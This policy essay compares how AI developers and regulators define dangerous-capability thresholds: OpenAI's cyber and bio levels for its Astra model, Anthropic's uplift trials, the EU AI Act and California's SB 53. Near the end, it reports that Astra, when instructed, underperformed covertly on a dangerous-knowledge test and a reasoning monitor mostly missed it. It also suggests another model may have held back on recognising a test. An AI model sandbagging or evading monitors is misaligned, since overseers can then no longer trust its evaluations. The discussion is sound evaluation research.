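Companies set thresholds for cyberattack and biological weapons by describing in words what a dangerous model could do, and then have to judge which test results fit the description. By contrast, a company can check a threshold for AI research against the trend in its models' scores.

### OpenAI's two cyber levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of cyberattack capability, High and Critical, and each contains alternatives joined by "or". A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, including by automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The word "including" allows for other ways to qualify.

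A model reaches Critical in one of two ways:

- With the help of tools, it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out complete, novel attack strategies against hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

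A model reaches the Critical threshold by meeting either of two demanding definitions, each of which combines several conditions. The first requires working exploits for flaws of every severity level, in many systems that are both hardened and critical.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

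Other companies have no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic left its cyber threshold undecided in version 2.2 of its policy and dropped the category in version 3.0. Anterola and colleagues point out that in April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, while Mythos Preview, which did better on "The Last Ones", triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway.

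### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

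By 18 August many of these workloads were still waiting for stronger protection. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it required its strictest safeguards because Astra models "may" have a Critical level of ability. It thus applied many of the measures meant for a Critical model before it had classified Astra as one. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

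OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same post, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later. The duty to halt development until Critical-level safeguards exist therefore had little effect after the classification. The August pauses had served much of the same purpose, but OpenAI chose which work could continue.

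Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside testers supplied some of the evidence on Astra but had no vote. Stelling and colleagues found that company policies often leave it unclear who has the final say. OpenAI's policy is clearer than most, but everyone involved in the decision is part of OpenAI.

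In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 it still described the update as future work, and in September it judged Astra by the 2025 definition.

### Which condition Astra met

OpenAI doesn't say which of the two conditions Astra met, but its summary of the finding and its strongest evidence both closely match the first, which is about zero-days.

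Some of that evidence comes from automated tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort. But the test uses publicly known flaws, so a model may have seen them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two zero-days. On another new test, in which all but one of the flaws were zero-days, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

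OpenAI's specialists then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, and told it to break into each. They supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the specialists found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It broke into the kernel within 12 hours.

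Both experiments closely match the first condition, since the flaws were new, the targets were hardened and the model was unaided. But they covered only two targets, and the condition specifies "many". Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, tested Astra more broadly, on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of Astra's attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

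OpenAI's evidence thus strongly supports "hardened" but only weakly supports "many", and the reverse is true of Irregular's. The Critical verdict is still reasonable, because longer runs or better scaffolds might well reveal more than a few weeks of testing did. But another company could have left Astra at High based on the same results.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. On CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, 32 percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show that Astra can sustain an attack, but not that it can devise novel strategies against hardened targets.

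OpenAI had to replace several of its tests to reach these findings. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise (a hacking contest) in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its own capture-the-flag test because it was saturated. The wording of the cyber levels didn't need to change, but OpenAI had to decide which new tests correspond to each level.

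### What "or" changes

If OpenAI had joined the two conditions with "and", Astra might not have met the Critical threshold on the same evidence. That would have been a mistake, because a model that can break into a current browser unaided is dangerous even if it is poor at strategy, which a person can supply. An any-of definition suits cases like this, where either condition is enough to make severe harm possible.

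OpenAI's wording also makes it harder to show that a model is below Critical, because the model must fail both conditions. Under a joint definition, failing either would be enough. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a model fails the first condition and 80% sure that it fails the second. If these judgements are independent, the assessor can be only 64% sure that it fails both, but 96% sure that it fails at least one. The two abilities are related in practice, so the real figures would both be closer to 80%. An assessor is therefore more likely to conclude "cannot rule out" under OpenAI's wording than under a joint definition.

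Another drawback is that the label is less informative. Someone who knows only that a model is Critical can't tell whether it is good at finding flaws, running whole campaigns or both, and the best safeguards may differ between these cases.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* makes the same structure more explicit by listing, for each type of attack, several combinations of abilities that would be enough to carry it out. A model poses the risk if it has every ability in any one combination. For example, a model that can only write deceptive emails poses little risk of taking over a large corporate network by itself, but the risk rises sharply if it can also exploit flaws and move between machines.

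To measure each ability, testers group tasks by difficulty and find the level at which a model's success rate falls to a threshold chosen in advance, such as 10%. If a model solves 98%, 80%, 35%, 12% and 0% of the tasks at five successive levels, a 10% threshold places it just above level four, and a 50% threshold places it between levels two and three. Anyone using this method must therefore state how reliable a model must be to count as dangerous. Neither Campbell's completion rule nor OpenAI's wording specifies this. OpenAI's specialists report success on a browser and on a kernel but give no success rate for either.

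### One sentence and four tests

OpenAI defines its High level for biological weapons in a single sentence, as meaningful help for novices compared with the tools available in 2021. None of its four tests for this level measures such help directly. The company believes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so the tests ask how experiments go wrong. Each test has an indicative threshold based on how well experts do.

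| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model trained to decline dangerous questions may know the answers. This matters most for the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra's refusals are equivalent to 16 questions and counting them as correct raises its score from well below the threshold to well above it. Astra passes three tests if refusals count as correct and two if they count as wrong. Counting them as correct gives an upper limit on what a model knows, so it is the right choice for showing that a model is not dangerous, but it is less convincing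 as evidence that a model is dangerous.

Because Astra passed three tests, OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI doesn't state how many tests a model has to pass, so this is not a count rule, although it resembles one. The company also thinks that two of the three tests Astra passed may be at or near saturation, and is considering retiring them. Astra passed one of the remaining two tests and failed the other.

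The fixed 2021 baseline keeps the standard from weakening as AI tools spread, but it is hard to test against. People recruited for a trial today have habits and knowledge formed with newer tools, and a researcher would have to remove those tools from their computers. OpenAI's question tests avoid this problem by comparing models with experts, but they don't measure how much more a novice can do than in 2021.

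A model reaches the Critical level for biology if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel threat without human intervention, given suitable equipment. OpenAI tests for this with four tasks in which the model predicts laboratory results about proteins and viruses. Astra reached none of the thresholds. It came closest on a test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored practically the same.

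OpenAI says three of these four thresholds are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired two earlier Critical tests. In one, some versions of the model had inferred from a software setting's name that each question had exactly one right answer. In the other, a program graded the model's designs, so a high score might have shown only that the model had learned to imitate the program's mistakes.

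### What each test covers

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into stages that run from planning, through obtaining materials and laboratory work, to preparation, delivery and avoiding detection. If *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the chances of completing each stage after the earlier ones, the chance of completing them all is their product:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

If one stage has a 1% chance of success, the whole attempt has at most a 1% chance, however much an AI model helps with the other stages. Some stages can succeed by more than one route, and two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one works. This model of an attack has the same form as Irregular's definition, in that all the requirements must be met but some can be met in more than one way.

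The paper then checks whether each of seven possible indicators is saturated, whether anyone outside one company has validated it, and which stages it covers.

| Indicator | Saturated in July 2026? | Validated outside one company? | Main stage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | no | yes | laboratory work |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | yes | yes | planning |
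| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | approaching | yes | planning to laboratory work |
| TroubleshootingBench | no | partly | laboratory work and preparation |
| Predicting how a biological sequence functions | no | partly, Anthropic only | laboratory work |
| Expert uplift trials | not applicable | partly, Anthropic only | nearly the whole process |
| Tests of agents using biological tools | unknown | partly, OpenAI only | obtaining materials |

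No indicator for biological weapons is at once unsaturated, validated across companies and informative about the whole process. Anterola and colleagues think "The Last Ones" meets all three conditions for cyberattack. They therefore propose a common threshold for cyberattack, but for biology they only specify what one would look like.

Some of their ratings look doubtful after OpenAI's September results. They describe the open-ended version of ProtocolQA as approaching saturation, but Astra remained below expert level on it even when refusals were counted as correct. By contrast, OpenAI now considers TroubleshootingBench close to saturation. They list sequence prediction as used only by Anthropic, which may also be out of date, since OpenAI's closest Critical test is a similar task from the same company, Dyno Therapeutics.

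The VCT is the strongest of the question-based tests. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, a level that models passed early. Anterola and colleagues give scores of about 30% for GPT-4o, 35% for Claude Opus 4, 41% for GPT-5 and 52% for GPT-5.5. SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped create the test, measured 57.8% for Astra after leaving out the questions it refused, the highest score SecureBio had seen. But Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on one of SecureBio's other knowledge tests and clearly worse on another.

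A score more than twice the expert average doesn't show that a model could guide a novice through the laboratory work, which the virologists can do themselves. High scores on ProtocolQA have the same limitation.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial comes closer to measuring how much a model helps, because it compares people who work on a task with the model to people who work without it. Anterola and colleagues report that participants in Anthropic's trials wrote protocols, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those who worked without it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors.

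The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so chance could explain both the rise toward the signal and the later fall. Suppose ten people average 30 points without the model and ten others average 59.1 with it, a ratio of 1.97. If one person in the second group had scored nine points more, the ratio would have been 2. A threshold at exactly 2 is much more precise than a trial of this size can support.

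Anterola and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 might also have recognised the test and held back, since recent models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated. In an earlier trial, the research organisation RAND gave one group only the internet and another the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference between the groups' attack plans.

A model can also provide large uplift without making success likely. If it doubles a participant's score from 5% to 10%, the protocol is still very poor. Anthropic seems to have taken this into account with Mythos Preview, noting that no single plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Requiring both is a sensible joint definition on a small scale. A good plan that owes little to the model isn't evidence that the model is dangerous, and a plan the model greatly improved poses little threat if it would still fail.

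Anthropic has two biological thresholds. The lower one covers models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and the higher one covers models that significantly help expert-backed teams that could cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since Claude Opus 4, the company has provisionally treated its models as past the lower threshold, as a precaution. It has also admitted that, on a very literal reading of the higher threshold, "many models already" give such teams significant help. It considers this reading unrelated to the risks it cares about and plans to revise the wording. A threshold defined in words can therefore become outdated too, if ordinary models come to provide help that counts as "significant".

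### Preconditions and triggers

Anterola and colleagues treat expert-level scores on the VCT and ProtocolQA as a precondition for their proposed biological threshold. A dangerous model must meet the precondition, but many harmless models may meet it too. The trigger is the indicator whose change brings a model into the dangerous class. Frontier models already score at expert level on the VCT, so another high score on it does not affect whether a model is in that class.

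The proposed trigger is a rise in attackers' chance of completing the stages that currently hold them back. These stages mostly require physical work or tacit skill, so better answers to planning questions would not count. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates into a range for the overall increase. The threshold might be a doubling at the 90th percentile of that range. Read literally, this threshold requires only a one-in-ten chance of at least a doubling, which makes it cautious.

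Nobody has yet collected the estimates that the trigger needs. Researchers can check estimates about cyberattacks against records of real breaches, but sophisticated modern biological attacks are so rare that no such records exist. Better ways of questioning experts could make their estimates more consistent but could not show that they were right. The paper warns that automated laboratories and biological design tools are weakening the physical obstacles to biological attacks, so experts would have to update their estimates regularly.

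Indicators in a joint definition can become preconditions as models improve, as Campbell's scaffold indicator did. If a class requires expert-level VCT scores, a successful uplift trial and general availability, the VCT requirement may be worth keeping even as a precondition, because it excludes small or specialised models with little effort. But a developer who announces that its model has met two of the three indicators may be reporting nothing new.

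### Ruling a model out

Karnofsky pointed out that easy tests can rule out a danger only while models fail them. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* relies on such tests for developers well behind the frontier, whose models can still fail them. Frontier developers can mostly no longer rule out dangers this way.

A test that every dangerous model passes is still nearly useless if almost all harmless models pass it too. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous and all of those pass. If only 20% of the harmless models pass, the test identifies the other 80% as harmless, and a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 36%. If 95% of the harmless models pass, the test identifies only 5% of them as harmless, and a pass raises the chance of danger only to about 10.5%.

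Developers can respond with harder tests, such as laboratory studies and longer trials, but these cost more and take more time. Meanwhile, they often apply safeguards because they can't show that a model is harmless. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence that it met the definition, and did the same for Astra. The written threshold describes what a model can do, but in practice the classification depends on whether the company can rule out that capability. This approach is cautious, and it means a model can enter the class because the tests got worse, even if it is no more capable than earlier models.

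For cyberattack, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in 25 days. It could run Astra against real software in a closed laboratory and see whether the attack worked. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so a precautionary classification for biological weapons may remain precautionary indefinitely.

A low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the model was trying to do well. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. Astra was following instructions, so the test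 doesn't show that it would underperform on its own. But the result weakens any conclusion that rests only on low scores, including the finding that Astra is below Critical in biology.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its dangerous levels of capability "critical capability levels". It runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches one of these levels. Crossing the threshold leads to a fuller assessment of whether the model has reached the level, but doesn't by itself put the model in the dangerous class.

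OpenAI similarly sets indicative thresholds for its automated tests. If a model crosses one, the Safety Advisory Group can order a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study, before deciding. If it crosses none, the group may conclude without further work that the model is below High.

The company should set a low threshold for the early-warning test and use the full assessment to exclude harmless models. An unnecessary alert takes some of the assessors' time, but a missed one may mean that nobody looks more closely. This approach works until the early-warning test saturates and every new frontier model sets off the alert. The company then has to carry out the full assessment every time or find a harder early-warning test.

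It is unusually hard to tell from test scores whether a model has reached Google DeepMind's second stage for biological weapons. A model reaches this level only if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm at severe scale. That added harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack as well as on the model. In November 2025, the company assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below this level, according to Anterola and colleagues. To check this assessment, an outsider would need the company's estimate of the added harm as well as the model's test results.

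## The EU AI Act's criteria for models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Systemic risk means a danger of large-scale harm, for example to public health or safety. Providers, the companies that place such models on the market, must notify the European Commission and then assess and reduce the risks. A public authority can decide whether a model belongs to this class, whereas companies write their own thresholds for cyberattack and biological weapons and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed them.

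Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal commentary from June 2026, compares a large general-purpose model to a jet engine that could power civilian or military aircraft. The danger comes from what the model can do, so the Act can apply before anyone knows how customers will use the model. The commentary uses Claude Mythos as its example because the risks the Act covers include finding and exploiting software flaws.

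### Three kinds of boundary

Article 3 of the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" in relative terms, as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, repeats this definition. Article 51 adds a fixed threshold. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Annex XIII lists criteria for the European Commission to weigh when it considers adding a model to the systemic-risk class by its own decision.

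The EU AI Act uses an any-of definition. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* (consolidated text of 27 July 2026), a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent in capabilities or impact. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to meet the first criterion, so its provider has to show why it should stay out of the class. Below that threshold, only evidence of high-impact capabilities or a designation puts a model in the class.

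The relative definition would be hard to apply by itself. It doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced", or whether a new model must match them in everything. Suppose model A scores 90 in programming and 60 in biology, while model B scores 70 and 85. A new model that scores 80 in both has a higher average than either, but doesn't match the top score in either subject. It would be in the class if models are compared by average score, but not if a new model must match both top scores.

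### Counting the operations

Provider and regulator can both work with a compute threshold before anyone has tested the model. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. But under Recital 111, the total also includes computation meant to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. If these take another 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

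This broad count avoids a mistake that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in early compute rules, which looked only at pre-training, the initial stage of training. Since then, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, has become more important, as has the compute a model uses while working on a user's task. The EU's count includes reinforcement learning before release but leaves out compute used on users' tasks. Yet AISI's tests of Mythos Preview suggested that a customer who pays for more tokens may get more out of the same model, with no change in its training compute.

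The compute threshold could be meant to cover every model with a given ability or only the most advanced models, and technical progress can require opposite changes for these two purposes. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third each year. An ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026, so the threshold would have to fall to a ninth of its original level to keep covering every model with that ability. But if leading developers also use more compute every year, the threshold would have to rise to cover only the most advanced models.

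The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that updates should ensure that the threshold continues to single out the most advanced models. This is consistent with Article 3, which in effect sets a baseline that moves with the most advanced models. Raising the threshold could therefore release a model from the presumption even though it is as dangerous as before.

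### Seven criteria to weigh

Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* and Springlex's *Annex XIII* reproduce, has seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, which the Commission can also infer from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how easily the model learns new tasks, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use
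- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
- the number of registered end users

The Commission has to take these criteria into account, but a model doesn't have to satisfy them all. Only the criterion on market reach includes a number, so for most of them it isn't clear what satisfying them would mean. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria.

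A joint definition that required a high value on all seven criteria would exclude some models that the Commission could make a case for designating. For example, a hypothetical small model with few users might be exceptionally good at designing biological sequences and able to operate laboratory software. The Commission could argue for designating it because of its capabilities. It could also argue for designating a model that is mediocre on every test, because of its impact, if 50,000 European businesses depended on it.

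Annex XIII most resembles a composite index with unpublished weights, so a company can't calculate the result in advance. A provider planning a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations knows exactly how far it is below the compute threshold for presumed systemic risk, but can only guess how close it is to being designated. On the other hand, a provider can't avoid designation just by staying slightly below that threshold.

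The first three criteria also largely measure the same thing, size, because training compute is roughly six times the product of parameters and tokens. If the Commission counted how many of the seven criteria indicated danger, a large model with unimpressive capabilities would start with three. This is a good reason to weigh the criteria instead of counting them, and to give the most weight to the evaluations.

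Under Annex XIII, the number of users is only one consideration, so a sufficiently capable model can count as having systemic risk before it is on general sale. Campbell's definition of a Mythos-class system, by contrast, requires wide availability.

### Ways in and out

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after the provider learns that it will. A company that plans a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run has finished. If the Commission discovers an unreported model with systemic risk, it can designate the model as such.

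Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the provider doesn't support the argument well enough, the Commission must reject it, and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines require the argument to be based on the model's capabilities.

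The relative definition is most useful when a model exceeds the fixed compute threshold but scores far below the leading models. Suppose a company trains such a model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2027. The model falls into the class because of its training compute, but the company can argue that its capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. As compute becomes cheaper, more ordinary models will be in this position. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, it will have to keep treating a common situation as an exception.

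The procedure is less helpful for models that age. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and can ask again six months after any decision to keep the designation. Article 52 has no equivalent for a model that entered the class through the compute presumption, since the provider presents its arguments with the original notification. On a literal reading, such a model that was among the best in 2025 would still be in the class in 2028 unless the Commission changed the threshold.

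### The rules in December 2026

The Commission can change the threshold, add other thresholds and supplement them with benchmarks through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself and that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It can amend the criteria in Annex XIII in the same way.

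The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in the summer of 2026. The consolidated text keeps the original training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations and sets no benchmark score alongside it. Some groundwork for other indicators exists in six reports by outside experts, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented in *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025). One report covers compute thresholds and another covers how to categorise general-purpose models. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class, but by December 2026 there was no confirmed designation under Annex XIII.

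Enforcement has moved faster than the definition of a model with systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, request access to a model for testing, require safeguards, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or have a model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set concerned safety, security and independent evaluations, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models.

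Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers still partly decide what counts as "frontier" and as safe. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as when a company stopped testing, without telling companies how to choose. Her objection is stronger for the relative definition than for the compute presumption. A provider can't change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, although it is usually the only one that knows how many it used. But when a provider argues that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, the choice of tests can determine whether it does.

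### Similarly safe or safer

The EU also uses a relative test for the narrower purpose of deciding how much work a model in the class requires. The test is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* explains that the Code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

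Under that chapter, a signatory normally has to bring in independent evaluators. It doesn't have to do so for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model is normally one that has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The signatory must also know the reference model well enough to compare the two, and have no other reason to consider its risk unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions together:

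- The signatory has no reason to believe that the ways in which the new model could cause the harm are materially different.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- There is no known difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or what the model has access to that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

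Suppose a company has fully assessed model R for cyberattack and now wants to release a cheaper model, N. Both take three tests.

| Test | Model R | Model N | Model N after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 55 | 51 | 46 |
| Writing exploits | 40 | 38 | 49 |
| Completing a cyber range | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Average | 41.7 | 39.7 | 39.7 |

N meets the condition on benchmarks because it is no better than R on any test. After more training, its average score is unchanged, but it now beats R by nine points at writing exploits. N then fails the condition unless the company can show that such a gain makes no material difference to the risk, which would be difficult. A composite index would have missed the change. Even without more training, N would fail the third condition if R was available only in a chat window and the company plans to give N a browser and a tool for running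 code.

Like METR's template, this uses several indicators together to define the models that need *less* scrutiny. It applies to one risk at a time, so N could qualify for cyberattack and still need outside evaluation for biological weapons.

Requiring the reference model to have been fully assessed also stops many small gains from adding up unnoticed, as Anthropic's comparison with its last assessed model did. This works only if a full assessment must include testing by outside evaluators.

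The Code's comparison is also better than marginal-risk clauses because its reference model must present an acceptable risk. Marginal-risk clauses let a company consider only the danger its model adds to what others have already released, even if those other models are dangerous. Stelling and colleagues warned about this practice. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that, at a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office took the view that providers may rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

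### Two frontiers, each a year wide

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "frontier" has no agreed meaning. It distinguishes definitions based on relative capability, on capability together with risk, and on training compute. The voluntary commitments AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 used nearly the same relative wording as Article 3. Two other definitions make the comparison more precise by adding a twelve-month period.

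The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. Brundage and colleagues, who propose independent audits of AI companies, instead count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general tests.

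To see how models leave these categories, suppose four Anthropic models were the only ones in the world, with the scores that Anterola and colleagues read from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. A model leaves the auditing category a year after a better one appears, and the Forum's category once another model at least as good has been *widely deployed* for a year.

| Model | Score | Release | Leaves the auditing category | Leaves the Forum's category |
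|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 138 | February 2025 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Opus 4.5 | 145 | November 2025 | February 2027 | February 2027 |
| Opus 4.6 | 152 | February 2026 | April 2027 | stays |
| Mythos Preview | 161 | April 2026, vetted partners only | stays | stays |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score stays at 138, but it was a frontier model under both definitions in October 2026 and under neither in December, because Opus 4.5 had by then been available for a year. The strictest reading of the EU's relative definition has no grace period, so under that reading Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have stopped qualifying as soon as Opus 4.5 appeared.

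The two twelve-month definitions give different results for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview raised the state of the art in April 2026, so Opus 4.6 leaves the auditing category a year later. But Anthropic never deployed Mythos Preview widely, so it doesn't count towards the Forum's comparison, and Opus 4.6 stays in the Forum's category. Outside this simplified example, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in June 2026, which would remove Opus 4.6 from the Forum's category by June 2027 at the latest. A company can thus keep its older models in that category for longer by restricting access to its newest one.

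Whether dropping a model after a year is a mistake depends on the purpose of the class. Brundage and colleagues want audits to concentrate on the most capable systems because people understand new systems least, and after a year of wide use people understand an unchanged model much better. That reasoning doesn't apply to protecting a model's weights from theft, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be as useful to a thief in December as in October.

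Brundage and colleagues acknowledge several problems with their definition. If progress on general tests slowed sharply, very few systems would remain in scope. For example, if the record hadn't moved for two years, a model would have to equal it to qualify. The Forum's category would then contain only the record holder, or no model at all if two old models were tied for the record. Brundage and colleagues' definition could also miss a specialised model that is dangerous in one field but scores poorly on general tests. The "or" in the Forum's definition could allow such a model to be included, provided it counts as general-purpose. For this case, Brundage and colleagues suggest a definition that a model would meet by reaching any one of several thresholds, one for general ability and others for particular risks.

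They also want any legal version of their threshold to be easy to change. They concede that regulations more often use measures of compute, revenue or spending, because these are easier to administer and companies can predict the result.

### Compute and revenue in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) combines two of these measures. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

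Every frontier developer must publish basic information about new frontier models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal model use. These heavier duties therefore depend on a definition that requires two indicators together. Three hypothetical developers show how this definition compares with the EU's presumption.

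| Training compute | Revenue last year | EU presumption | Lighter duties in California | Heavier duties in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ | $5 billion | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | $60 million | yes | yes | no |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | $5 billion | yes | no | no |

The first two developers could have trained equally dangerous models. The revenue condition identifies companies that can afford the paperwork and spares start-ups a burden that might stop them from competing. But it also exempts a well-funded laboratory with a very capable model and very few customers from the heavier duties, even though the laboratory has strong reasons to use its model internally. A developer can also enter or leave the class on 1 January because of the previous year's sales, even if its models haven't changed. Counting affiliates' revenue at least prevents a large company from avoiding the duties by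 training its models in a small subsidiary.

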